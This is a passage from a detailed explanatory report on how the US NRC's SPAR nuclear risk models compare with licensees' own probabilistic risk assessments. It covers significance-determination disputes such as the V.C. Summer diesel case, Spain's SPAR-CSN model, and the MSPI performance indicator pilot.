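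In 2015 the NRC aimed to make 10 to 12 major model updates a year, a rate that would cover all 75 models in six to eight years. It completed only six in fiscal 2015 because of limited resources, although it also made smaller changes to about 30 models for particular events and updated the failure data more widely.

The SPAR models depend most on licensees' work for accidents that start with fires or earthquakes. The NRC said in 2007 that the models did not simulate how a fire grows and spreads. The analysts took fire scenarios from studies that licensees had submitted and supplemented them with generic information. By 2015, 22 of the 75 models included fires and external hazards. For the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the analysts took the fire scenarios from a model built to meet a fire-protection standard.

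The NRC's models can also have gaps because the licensees' models do. In 2005 the agency planned models of low-power operation and shutdown for only 15 to 20 plants, and Cheok said they were harder to build where the licensee had none. Apostolakis objected that earlier PRAs had found the risk during shutdown comparable to the risk at power. One of his colleagues suggested that an NRC model might encourage licensees to develop their own.

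| Part of a SPAR model | Main source | Independence from the licensee's PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates and initiating-event frequencies | National operating experience | High |
| Human error probabilities | SPAR-H, with plant information | Moderate |
| Plant layout and equipment | Licensee's documents and plant visits | Low, but mostly factual |
| Success criteria | Largely licensees' PRAs | Low, except where the NRC has done its own calculations |
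| Fire scenarios | Largely licensees' studies | Low |

Suppose the NRC builds a SPAR model of the invented plant with national data, including a 5 per cent common-cause fraction for the diesels. The NRC takes the time available for the last operator action from Team A's PRA and, like Team A, arrives at a failure probability of 0.1. The SPAR model's CDF is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with Team A's original 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, which reveals that Team A left out the common-cause term.

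Team A then adds the term, and the two models agree. But if the crew has much less time than Team A assumed and Team B's figure of 0.5 is right, both results are too low by a factor of five. The comparison can't show this, because both models use the same time estimate.

### Checking the success criteria

NRC staff acknowledge this problem. Dennis, Campbell and Helton (2018) write in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* that the success criteria in SPAR are largely based on those in the licensees' PRAs. Some licensees had used conservative design calculations and others more realistic ones. As a result, plants that should behave alike in an accident sometimes had different criteria, and these differences carried over into the SPAR models.

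In 2011 the NRC published its own calculations in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* (NUREG-1953). The report calls the inconsistencies a "natural outcome" of the way the SPAR models developed. The staff simulated accidents at Surry, a PWR in Virginia, and Peach Bottom, a BWR in Pennsylvania, with MELCOR, one of the agency's computer codes for severe accidents. They treated the core as damaged once the fuel cladding reached 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). They varied the equipment available and calculated whether and when the cladding would reach that temperature.

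The calculations confirmed many of the existing assumptions and led the NRC to change several others:

- In the models for six PWRs similar to Surry, feed and bleed now needed one relief valve instead of two.
- In the same models, one pressurised water tank or one high-pressure pump was enough in the early stages of a large pipe break. The models had previously required two tanks.
- In the models for many BWRs, two of the small pumps that serve the control rods could keep the core cool after a larger system had worked for a time. One was enough late in an accident.

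A change of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose each relief valve has a 0.01 probability of failing to open and 5 per cent of failures disable both. If the plant needs both valves, the probability of insufficient flow is about 0.02. If it needs only one, the probability is about 0.0006. The effect on CDF would be smaller, because operators must also start feed and bleed in time, and they may fail to do so under either criterion.

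All the listed changes reduced the amount of equipment a plant needed, so they would tend to lower the SPAR estimates. For the relief valves, the NRC adopted the less demanding criterion that Cheok had said a licensee might justify. The NRC had done its own calculation, so the two sides' models could agree on this criterion for a better reason than copying. The staff also found support for some other changes but did not make them, because other assumptions in the SPAR models prevented it.

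The NRC has since extended the work, publishing further calculations in 2014 and a study of the Byron plant in Illinois in 2016. It planned to apply the Byron study to similar four-loop Westinghouse PWRs. A later study covered Duane Arnold, a BWR in Iowa. Dennis and colleagues planned to test how many relief valves a BWR needs to lower its pressure, and whether pumps would still work after the containment had failed. They also wanted to examine what happens after the first 24 hours of an accident, which most PRAs don't model.

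These studies cover selected accidents at representative plants, so many success criteria still rest on the licensees' work. Simulation still requires judgement. Dennis and colleagues note that differences in modelling, and between users of the same code, can produce different requirements for very similar plants. They therefore planned to vary the assumptions and report how much the results changed.

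### Who checks the regulator's models?

In 2006 a contractor working for the NRC Office of the Inspector General found weak configuration control of the SPAR models. Some regional analysts were using versions newer than the documentation, so they could not look up what had changed or why. The contractor warned that this could lead to inconsistent assessments. It also could not fully establish which quality-assurance requirements applied to SAPHIRE.

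In its 2007 paper, the NRC reported that the Idaho laboratory had introduced a new quality-assurance programme for its software that April. The agency was also revising a handbook for its risk analysts to include a formal process for keeping the models up to date. It postponed a full check of SAPHIRE until the next version, and the Inspector General's staff accepted this. An NRC audit of the software programme in January 2015 found no significant problems.

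The SPAR models do not have to meet the same requirements as the PRAs that licensees use to support changes to their licences. In 2007 NRC staff decided that evaluating SPAR under Regulatory Guide 1.200 was neither necessary nor worth the cost. In 2010 the staff arranged peer reviews of two models, one for a PWR and one for a BWR, against the ASME/ANS standard, with help from industry experts. The reviewers praised the models' structure and level of detail but recommended improvements. By August 2015 the NRC had completed the improvements it considered most important, but it still did not maintain the models under Regulatory Guide 1.200.

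The NRC justifies this by how it uses the models. Staff generally use SPAR to sort and prioritise events, while a licensee may use its PRA to get a lasting change to its licence. A simpler model can be good enough for sorting events if someone examines the important cases more closely. But when the two models disagree, a licensee can fairly point out that its own has been peer reviewed, while most SPAR models have not. In January 2017 one licensee asked the NRC to use the licensee's model in certain inspection cases if the two differed significantly and the licensee's was peer reviewed and more detailed.

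### Spain's independent model

Spain's nuclear regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear (CSN), also decided that reviewing licensees' models was not enough. Meléndez, Sánchez-Perea and colleagues (2022), in *Standardized Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*, argue that regulators find it very hard to keep track of the many assumptions in a licensee's PRA, even after a peer review. The CSN and the Technical University of Madrid therefore built SPAR-CSN, a generic model of a three-loop Westinghouse PWR.

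The team first compared the event trees and success criteria in Spanish PRAs, the American SPAR models and other models, then the fault trees, operator actions and failure data. Where the models differed in important ways, CSN experts chose a common approach. The first version had 14 main event trees and 18 safety systems, and gave a CDF of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

This method reveals disagreements before anyone chooses an assumption. An analyst who adapts one licensee's PRA may never learn that another plant's analysts made a different choice. SPAR-CSN is therefore independent of any one licensee, but it is much less independent of established practice because the experts still chose largely from what other analysts had done. The team took the times for operator actions from Spanish licensees' documents and the equipment data from American publications, and it used SPAR-H for human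 error.

The team tested SPAR-CSN on a loss of grid power at North Anna in Virginia, where both reactors had shut down after an earthquake. The model calculated a core damage probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, close to the published figure of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The agreement suggests that the model works as intended, but it is weak evidence that either figure is right, because SPAR-CSN shares data and methods with the American models.

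The CSN then adapted the generic model to one Spanish plant. In *Application Of The Generic And Specific SPAR-CSN Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*, Herrero-Otero, Meléndez and colleagues (2022) analysed the same two incidents with both versions.

| Incident | Generic model | Plant-specific model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 |
| Reactor shutdown with a failed feedwater pump | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 |

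The first gap arose mainly because the generic model left out room-cooling units, and the second because the specific model assigned a higher probability to linked operator errors. Apostolakis had worried about this kind of loss when he questioned standardisation. A factor of about two is modest for this field, but it came from only one round of adapting the model to a real plant.

A regulator could instead review the licensees' models without building its own, as the NRC largely does for licence changes. Reviewers can then use all the detail in the licensee's model, and the regulator does not have to maintain dozens of models. But the reviewers start from the licensee's description of what could go wrong and have to notice what is missing. The CSN's experts faced the same problem, though comparing several models gave them more chances to spot an omission.

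### SPAR in 2026

In early 2026, the NRC's web page on its use of risk information, *Operating Reactors Sub-Arena*, still listed SPAR and the maintenance of SAPHIRE as ongoing activities. The NRC's oversight programme covered 95 reactors in the 2025 assessment, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. One of them, Palisades in Michigan, had not yet restarted.

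The inspections that supply much of the work for the SPAR models are changing. In February 2026, King proposed changes to routine inspections and to how the NRC screens its findings (*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, 2026). The Commission voted for a leaner programme on 25 March. The leaner programme and related changes, some still proposed, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

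Fewer inspections could mean fewer findings to analyse, which would save effort. But if licensees still tend to report plant changes only when a finding makes them relevant, the NRC would also have fewer chances to discover that a SPAR model is out of date.

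## What happens when the regulator's number and the licensee's differ?

The NRC and a licensee usually compare numbers after an inspector finds a fault at the plant. An inspector's finding is about the plant itself, unlike a peer reviewer's, which is about the PRA. NRC staff estimate how much the fault raised the core damage frequency (CDF), normally with a SPAR model, and the licensee can reply with an estimate from its own PRA. The size of the increase determines how much extra inspection the plant gets.

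### Green, white, yellow and red

The NRC calls this procedure the significance determination process. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), staff first decide whether the licensee's lapse was more than minor. If so, the lapse becomes an inspection finding and staff give it one of four colours.

| Colour | ΔCDF per reactor-year | Usual consequence |
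|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10⁻⁶ | The licensee corrects the problem under routine inspection |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | An additional inspection of the causes and the repairs |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | A broader additional inspection |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | The most extensive inspection, with senior NRC managers involved |

Analysts multiply the increase in CDF by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted. A fault that raises the CDF by 10⁻⁴ for a tenth of a year therefore counts as 10⁻⁵.

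Even a white finding can occupy a licensee for months. ANS's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* describes a recent one at a South Carolina plant. The plant stays under closer oversight until NRC inspectors confirm the root cause and check that the licensee has done enough to prevent a recurrence. The licensee had 30 days to appeal.

The initial screening also involves judgement. According to ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, NRC staff proposed moving the screening criteria into the significance determination process and adjusting the threshold as part of the 2026 inspection reforms, partly to make the decision less subjective. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the Commission has since approved changes to the screening.

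### Sixty days without a diesel

Suppose one of the two diesels at the invented plant fails a test. The licensee concludes that the diesel could not have run at any time in the previous 60 days, but does not know why. Teams A and B each calculate the ΔCDF with their original models.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power, per year | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The other diesel fails | 0.03 | 0.08 |
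| Power not restored in time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Last operator action fails | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CDF with one diesel out | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Normal CDF | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Increase while the diesel is out | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Increase × 60/365 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Colour | White | Yellow |

Team B gets 0.08 because it thinks one diesel failure in twenty has a cause that disables both machines. Since nobody knows why the first diesel failed, there is a 0.05 chance that the same cause has disabled the second. Adding the ordinary 0.03 gives about 0.08. Team A's model has no common-cause term, so the first failure doesn't change its estimate for the second machine.

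The teams disagree about two numbers, but only one of them determines the colour. If Team A accepted 0.08 for the second diesel, its result would rise to 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is still white. If it accepted Team B's 0.5 for the operators instead, it would get 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is yellow. An NRC analyst with limited time should therefore investigate whether the crew could carry out that last action.

### Comparing cut sets

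At the subcommittee meeting of November 2005, NRC staff and contractors described how they handle such disputes. In the NRC transcript, John Schroeder of the Idaho laboratory says that the licensee often arrives with one list of cut sets and the NRC's regional analyst with another. The analyst checks the entries on the licensee's list that would make the accident less likely, such as a different system lineup or a recovery, in which operators restore something that has failed.

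For the invented plant, both lists would have the same combination at the top: the grid fails, the second diesel fails, power does not return and the operators miss their last chance to act. The analyst could see at once that the lists differ only in two probabilities. Team A would then have to show that the crew has a procedure for that last action, can reach the equipment in the dark and has enough time.

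Schroeder's laboratory took calls about such disagreements perhaps once or twice a month, and sometimes only once a quarter. Michael Cheok of the NRC said the two sides' results matched in most cases. But when the chairman, George Apostolakis, asked how often the NRC disagreed with a utility, Cheok had no statistics available.

Steve Long, who worked on significance determinations at the NRC, said that any result other than green usually led to a discussion with the licensee. "The worse the color, the more arguments we get into," he told the subcommittee. Many of the arguments concerned some aspect of the fault that neither model represented in detail, so the two sides had to decide how to model it. Sometimes NRC staff agreed with the licensee's approach and settled on green.

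Schroeder's comparisons suggest why the models can give similar figures for a plant's normal risk but different figures for the risk from a fault. When the laboratory benchmarked the SPAR models, it concentrated on the events that contributed most to risk. The models' figures were close for those events and further apart the less an event contributed. But a fault changes which events matter. A backup pump that hardly affects the CDF while both diesel generators work may become critical when one is out, and neither side may have had a reason to check its figure for that pump before then.

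The NRC does not keep every refinement made during a dispute. Long said that analysts add detail only to the few accident sequences affected by the fault, and that the additions may not be valid in the rest of the model. If the laboratory had to maintain them all, the SPAR models would become unevenly detailed and unreliable for analyzing the next event. The NRC and a licensee can therefore settle a dispute while their permanent models differ as much as before.

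### V.C. Summer, 2023

A dispute at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina closely resembles the invented example. On 2 November 2022, fuel began to leak from a cracked pipe during a 24-hour test of one of the plant's two emergency diesels. Operators stopped the engine after about six hours. Fuel pipes and fittings on the two diesels had also cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020, and the licensee, Dominion Energy, had replaced the parts without fixing the underlying weakness.

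In October 2023, NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023) rated the finding preliminarily yellow, with a ΔCDF of 2.92 × 10⁻⁵, 96 per cent of it from fires. In the dominant accidents, a fire disrupted the normal power supply and the other diesel was unavailable. The crew then failed to connect backup power from a nearby hydroelectric station's switchyard and to control a steam-driven cooling pump after the batteries ran down.

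The NRC analyst also tested how far the licensee's assumptions would change the result by putting some of them into the SPAR model.

| Assumption | SPAR model | Licensee's model |
|---|---|---|
| Operators fail to connect the hydro switchyard | 0.044 | 0.074 |
| Operators fail to control the steam-driven pump without batteries | 0.30 | 0.016 |
| Steam-driven pump during certain fires | Always lost | 0.059 chance of failing |
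| Hydro switchyard supply during a switchyard fire | 0.044 chance that operators fail to connect it | Always lost |

The NRC's and the licensee's estimates for the operators' control of the pump differed by a factor of 19. But the licensee was more optimistic than the NRC about the pump and more pessimistic about the hydro supply, so the differences largely cancelled and the totals were close at this stage. With the licensee's values, the ΔCDF was 3.60 × 10⁻⁵, slightly higher than the NRC's estimate. Dominion's preliminary estimate was also in the low 10⁻⁵ range.

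The analyst tried three other variations, all of which gave yellow results. Treating the diesel as failed for the whole period, without allowing for the hours it could still have run, gave 4.22 × 10⁻⁵. Doubling the chance that operators would fail to connect the hydro supply gave 5.81 × 10⁻⁵. Giving no credit for the portable emergency equipment that US plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident gave 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

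The NRC gave Dominion 40 days to reply in writing or to present its case at a conference that the public could observe. A licensee that did neither would lose its right to appeal. Dominion chose the conference, and in late October its head of nuclear operations sent the NRC a new analysis by the consulting firm Jensen Hughes (Carr (2023), in *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation*).

The consultants argued that the earlier estimate was too pessimistic because Dominion's PRA left out the portable equipment. The NRC had included it but found it made little difference, because in the most important accidents the steam-driven pump failed early and the core would be damaged before anyone could set up a portable pump. The consultants replied that the cracked diesel would have run for six hours before failing. During that time it could power another cooling pump while the heat produced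 by the shut-down reactor fell. They calculated that the crew would then have until twelve hours after the start of the accident to restore water to the steam generators, which left time to connect a portable pump or a pumper truck.

On 28 December the NRC made the finding white (NRC (2023)). According to AP's *South Carolina Nuclear Plant’s Cracked Pipes Get Downgraded Warning From Nuclear Officials*, it did so after Dominion showed that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency. The running time alone cannot explain the change, because the NRC's first analysis had already assumed that the generator would last 9 to 19 hours, depending on the date. The consultants' analysis added a calculation of what the crew could do in those hours. If the NRC based the final colour on its estimate of ΔCDF, that estimate must have fallen by a factor of about three or more.

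Long described this kind of argument in 2005. Exchanging input values had hardly changed the result, but an aspect that neither side had fully modelled was enough to change the colour. The NRC analyst had noted in the preliminary evaluation that credit for the portable equipment could reduce the estimate.

However, licensees have much more reason to look for evidence that lowers an estimate than for evidence that raises it. The stated scope of the consultants' report included further refinements "to reduce the calculated conditional increase in risk". The consultants did leave out some equipment that might have helped, and a walk through the turbine building led them to add equipment to some fire scenarios and remove it from others. But the NRC still has to look for omissions that make the licensee's estimate too low. The consultants also noted that their changes applied only to this evaluation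 and did not update the plant's permanent fire PRA.

### Differences of 2 to 800

Lochbaum (2015), in *Atomic Speedometers*, compared the NRC's risk estimates with the licensees' for yellow and red findings made since 2000. The estimates were closest for a backup shutdown facility at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, where the NRC's was twice the licensee's. They were furthest apart for flood protection at Watts Bar in Tennessee, where the NRC's was nearly 800 times the licensee's. Lochbaum concluded that the models were useless for making decisions until their results came closer together.

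He chose the cases by the colour the NRC had given them, so the NRC's figure is likely to be the higher one. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose there are 160 faults, each with a true ΔCDF of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC and the licensee estimate each one independently and without bias. Each side is right half the time, ten times too high a quarter of the time and ten times too low a quarter of the time.

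| NRC's estimate | Number of faults | Licensee ten times too low | Licensee right | Licensee ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ (green) | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ (white) | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ (yellow) | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Someone who looked only at the 40 yellow findings would see the NRC's figure exceed the licensee's by a factor of 10 in twenty cases and by a factor of 100 in ten, and never fall below it. Across all 160 faults, the NRC's figure would be higher in 50 cases, lower in 50 and equal in 60.

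Settled disputes strengthen the selection effect. When a licensee persuades the NRC to lower its risk estimate far enough, as at V.C. Summer, the finding becomes white and drops off a list of yellow and red findings. Cases in which the two sides failed to agree then make up a larger share of the list.

This selection weakens Lochbaum's comparison as evidence about the models in general, but it did not create the disagreement at Watts Bar. Each colour band is a factor of ten wide, so the factor of 800 there spans almost three bands, and a finding that was yellow on the NRC's figure could easily have been green on the licensee's. The factor of two at Oconee is much less serious. If estimates fall evenly across a band on a logarithmic scale, doubling one changes its colour only about 30 per cent of the time.

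Cheok's statement that most results matched is compatible with Lochbaum's figures, because Cheok was talking about findings in general and Lochbaum about the most serious ones. Neither gives a rate of disagreement for all findings. Long's explanation, that disputes are often about how to represent the particular fault, fits V.C. Summer well. If it also holds elsewhere, improving the general agreement between SPAR models and PRAs would not prevent many of the largest disputes.

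### The analysts' handbook

Some of these choices come up after almost every fault, and the NRC has set conventions for them in a handbook for its own analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (third revision, December 2025). The handbook's first objective is to make the staff's results more consistent. It draws on analyses of more than 900 accident precursors and on many significance determinations.

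| Question | Convention |
|---|---|
| How long was the equipment unavailable if it failed when last used, or if the cause is unknown? | The whole time since it last worked, plus repair time |
| What if it could have failed at any time since, for example through corrosion? | Half the time since it last worked, plus repair time |
| What if it deteriorates only while running? | From the point when it could no longer have run for 24 hours, plus repair time |
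| What if the fault is more than a year old? | Usually one year |
| How long must equipment run after an accident begins? | Normally 24 hours |
| Does a successful test of the other diesel lower the chance of common-cause failure? | No |

Timing conventions can change a result's colour. If the diesel at the invented plant had corroded gradually, analysts would count 30 days instead of 60, halving both teams' results. Team A's result would still be white and Team B's yellow, but a result of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ would drop from yellow to white.

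Shared conventions also help the NRC and licensees agree. For V.C. Summer, Dominion's consultants used the handbook's method for equipment that deteriorates while running and counted 169 days, while the NRC counted 162. That difference would change the result by only about 4 per cent.

Licensees may find the convention on the second diesel harder to accept. When one diesel fails, they normally test the other, and it normally works. NRC analysts still raise the probability of common-cause failure, because a poor maintenance practice that can disable both diesels will usually have disabled only one by the time of the test. The analysts want to measure the risk that the licensee's lapse created, and that risk could have existed even though the second diesel worked.

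The handbook includes a calculation for three diesels, only one of which is needed. Each has a 0.027 probability of failing while running, and about 0.35 per cent of failures have a cause that disables all three. Before any failure, the probability that one cause disables them all is 0.0035 × 0.027, or about 9 × 10⁻⁵. Once one diesel has failed, the factor of 0.027 no longer applies, so the probability is 0.0035. With some smaller terms included, the total probability that all three fail rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.9 × 10⁻³, a factor of 37.

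In the NRC's data for groups of three diesels, about 1.5 per cent of failures to run also disable at least one other machine, which is much closer to the 1 per cent that Team A might defend than to Team B's 5 per cent. If Team B used 1.5 per cent, its estimate for the 60-day fault would fall from 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, but the finding would still be yellow.

The SPAR models had their own errors in this area. At some sites, one reactor can draw on the other's diesels, and the models assumed that diesels at different reactors were as likely to fail from a shared cause as diesels at the same reactor. In some analyses, this assumption contributed more to the risk than anything else. NRC staff made a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10 per cent involved similar equipment at more than one reactor. Analysts now multiply the relevant factors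 by 0.1 until better estimates are available.

Some models had also counted the same shared failures more than once. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes a site where the SPAR models put five diesels into seven overlapping groups, when one group per model would have been enough. Both errors tended to make the NRC's estimates too high, so the licensee's estimate may have been more accurate in some past disputes.

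The conventions apply to the NRC's analysts, who may depart from them in unusual cases if they document their reasons. The NRC handbook covers two methods of estimating human error, SPAR-H and the newer IDHEAS-ECA, but an analyst using either must still judge how difficult an action would be for a particular crew. For the 60-day fault, the handbook could settle how long the diesel was out and how to treat the second machine, but the colour would still depend on whether the analyst put the operators' chance of failure nearer 0.1 or 0.5.

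## What happened when a safety indicator was computed from each plant's own model?

The NRC also judges plants by performance indicators, which licensees calculate from their equipment records. In the early 2000s, the indicators for safety systems measured how long equipment was out of service, with mostly the same limits for every plant. They did not measure how often equipment failed, and one cooling-water fault could count against several systems. The NRC and the industry developed the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) to replace them. It gives more weight to the equipment that matters most at each plant. The weights come from the licensee's own PRA, so a modelling choice can make a plant look safer even though its equipment fails just as often.

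### From importance to colour

According to NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, published in 2005, licensees calculate the index separately for emergency power, high-pressure injection, heat removal systems such as auxiliary feedwater, residual heat removal, and cooling water. In outline, the formula is:

MSPI = Σ B × (current failure probability − baseline) + Σ B × (current fraction of time out of service − baseline)

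The sums run over the components and trains of one system. The current values reflect the last three years, and the baselines represent performance that the NRC considers acceptable. B is the Birnbaum importance, which is how much the CDF rises when one component goes from working to failed. Licensees derive it from the Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), the share of the CDF that comes from cut sets containing the component's failure:

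B = CDF × FV ÷ the component's failure probability

In Team A's original model of the invented plant, every cut set includes both diesels, so FV is 1 for each diesel. B is 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.03, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

The index approximates the change in CDF, and it turns from green to white at 10⁻⁶. Suppose three bad years raise the estimated failure probability of each diesel from 0.03 to 0.04. The middle column shows the result if Team B halves its estimate for the last operator action.

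| | Team B | Team B, operator estimate halved | Team A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last operator action fails | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Birnbaum importance of each diesel | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Contribution of each diesel | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Index for both diesels | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Colour | White | Green | Green |

The diesels perform equally badly in all three columns. Halving their importance halves their contribution to the indicator, which is enough to turn it green. The same thing happens whenever analysts assume that a plant has a more reliable fallback, because the equipment it backs up then matters less.

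These figures use the industry's draft formula, which ignored common-cause failure. NRC staff recommended including it, because a higher failure rate usually also means more joint failures. With Team B's 5 per cent common-cause fraction, the index in the first column would rise to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. For one highly redundant system in the pilot, including common-cause failure cut the number of failures needed to turn the indicator white from more than 30 to five or six.

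NRC's *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment & Plant Operations Subcommittees* (2004), a meeting transcript, records an objection to tying the indicator so closely to risk. Committee member William Shack said the index gave a plant credit for all its other ways of coping, which could hide a real problem. "When this performance indicator is good, I'm not so sure that things are good," he said. Patrick Baranowsky of the NRC disagreed, pointing out that the index reacts to changes of about 10⁻⁶ when a plant's total CDF may be nearer 10⁻⁴.

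### The pilot at 20 reactors

From September 2002 to February 2003, licensees tried out the index on 20 reactors at Braidwood, Hope Creek, Limerick, Millstone, Palo Verde, Prairie Island, Salem, San Onofre, South Texas and Surry. The NRC then repeated the calculations with the 11 SPAR models that covered these reactors.

In the NRC's earlier benchmarking, the CDFs from its SPAR models and the licensees' models were mostly within a factor of two or three of each other. The importances of individual components agreed much less. The table gives each SPAR result divided by the licensee's. The importance columns are geometric means over the most important components, those with a Birnbaum importance above 10⁻⁵ per year.

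| Plant model | CDF, original SPAR | Importance, original SPAR | CDF, adjusted SPAR | Importance, adjusted SPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braidwood 1 | 3.12 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| Hope Creek | 1.89 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Limerick 1 | 2.22 | 3.52 | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Millstone 2 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Millstone 3 | 2.06 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Palo Verde 1 | 1.28 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Prairie Island 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
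| Salem 1 | 1.68 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| San Onofre 2 | 1.84 | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.82 |
| South Texas 1 | 1.27 | 0.12 | 1.21 | 0.37 |
| Surry 1 | 1.33 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 5.28 |

At Surry the two original CDFs differed by only a third, but the importances differed by a factor of about 100 on average. An average can also hide large differences in both directions. At Braidwood, the original SPAR model made a diesel-driven feedwater pump nearly 14 times as important as the licensee's PRA did, and one of the charging pumps a twenty-fifth as important.

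Donald Dube, who managed the verification for the NRC, told the subcommittees that models with matching CDFs could give components very different importances. One reason was how the models treated a loss of cooling water, which can start an accident as well as disable the equipment needed to stop one. About two-thirds of the pilot plants used PRAs that calculated the frequency of this loss with a fault tree linked to the rest of the model. Others entered a single number, taken from industry experience or a separate calculation. Both approaches can give the same CDF, but with a single number, the importance of the cooling-water pumps doesn't include their part in causing the accident. The choice of approach changed a component's importance by anywhere from less than 1 per cent to a factor of ten or more.

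The SPAR models also lacked these fault trees, so for cooling-water components the NRC's figure was not necessarily better. Staff recommended that licensees either add the fault trees or apply a correction that would slightly overstate the importances.

### Which differences changed the index?

The NRC compared the index results for the last quarter of 2002, five for each reactor. With the original SPAR models, staff counted three differences in colour among the 100 results, but their table shows four: heat removal at both Braidwood units and emergency power at both Surry units. The NRC's model gave the worse colour in all four cases.

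This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because most equipment was performing close to its baseline, which keeps the index near zero whatever the weights. The NRC therefore also calculated how much one more failure than expected would add to the index. For the original SPAR models, the differences between the two sides' results had an average standard deviation of 9.6 × 10⁻⁷, almost as large as the distance from zero to the white threshold.

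Staff then went through the cut sets and adjusted the SPAR models, stopping when most of the importances were between 0.3 and 3 times the licensee's. Occasionally the licensee changed its PRA instead. With the adjusted models, index values above 10⁻⁷ generally agreed within a factor of three. But this agreement is not independent confirmation, because staff had adjusted the models to produce it. Some of the changes broke the NRC's rules for SPAR models. At Braidwood, for example, staff cut the frequency of losing service water to about an eighteenth of the SPAR value.

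The adjusted models were more useful for finding out which disagreements mattered. Analysts at the Idaho laboratory put the SPAR assumptions back one group at a time and recalculated the index. Only three groups had a large effect, which the NRC defined as more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ for one additional failure.

The clearest case was Braidwood, where the models again differed on how many relief valves are needed for feed and bleed. The number was one in the licensee's PRA and two in the SPAR model. The licensee's PRA therefore had a more reliable fallback if auxiliary feedwater failed, which made the auxiliary feedwater pumps less important.

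| Model used for the heat removal index | Braidwood 1 | Braidwood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee's PRA | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ (white) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ (green) |
| Original SPAR | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ (yellow) | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ (white) |
| Adjusted SPAR, one valve needed | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ (white) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ (green) |
| Adjusted SPAR, two valves needed | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ (yellow) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ (white) |

Changing this one success criterion multiplied the index by six at one unit and by eight at the other. Dube did not say the licensee was wrong, and he noted some signs that one valve might be enough.

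Dube was more critical of Salem. Its licensee's estimate of how often the plant would lose service water was about 30 times lower than the figure in the SPAR model, and he personally thought it was lower than analysts would normally estimate. At Millstone 2, the licensee had redefined its categories of pipe break and their frequencies, and the NRC could not match them. Ten assumptions differed, and staff did not establish which of them caused the gap.

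By contrast, twofold or threefold differences in the failure probabilities of individual components had almost no effect on the index. A reviewer with limited time would therefore learn more from checking success criteria and the frequencies of major initiating events than from refining failure rates.

### The task group on PRA quality

An NRC division stopped development of the index in March 2004, but in October a task group began working out how good a PRA had to be to support it. The group had three members from the NRC, one from the South Texas plant and one from a consulting firm. *Recommendations of the MSPI PRA Quality Task Group* (Parry, 2004) sets out the group's conclusions.

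The group expected licensees' results to vary even if every PRA met the ASME standard at the specified capability categories. The variation would come from differences in the level of detail and in the choice of method, particularly for human error. No requirement sets how far analysts must go in crediting alternative sources of water, such as fire pumps, so some PRAs may include them and others may not. Licensees' estimates of human error in lowering the reactor's pressure still varied significantly, as they had in the Individual Plant Examinations. Two similar plants could therefore have different numbers of failures before their indicators turned white.

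The group worried mainly about choices that made a system look less important than it was. For each system, it listed the features most likely to have that effect.

| System | Modelling choices that strongly affect its importance |
|---|---|
| Emergency power | How soon grid power returns; use of another unit's supply or a gas turbine; battery life; common-cause failure of the diesels |
| High-pressure injection | Frequency of small and medium pipe breaks; use of fire water or other pumps; operators' success in lowering the pressure |
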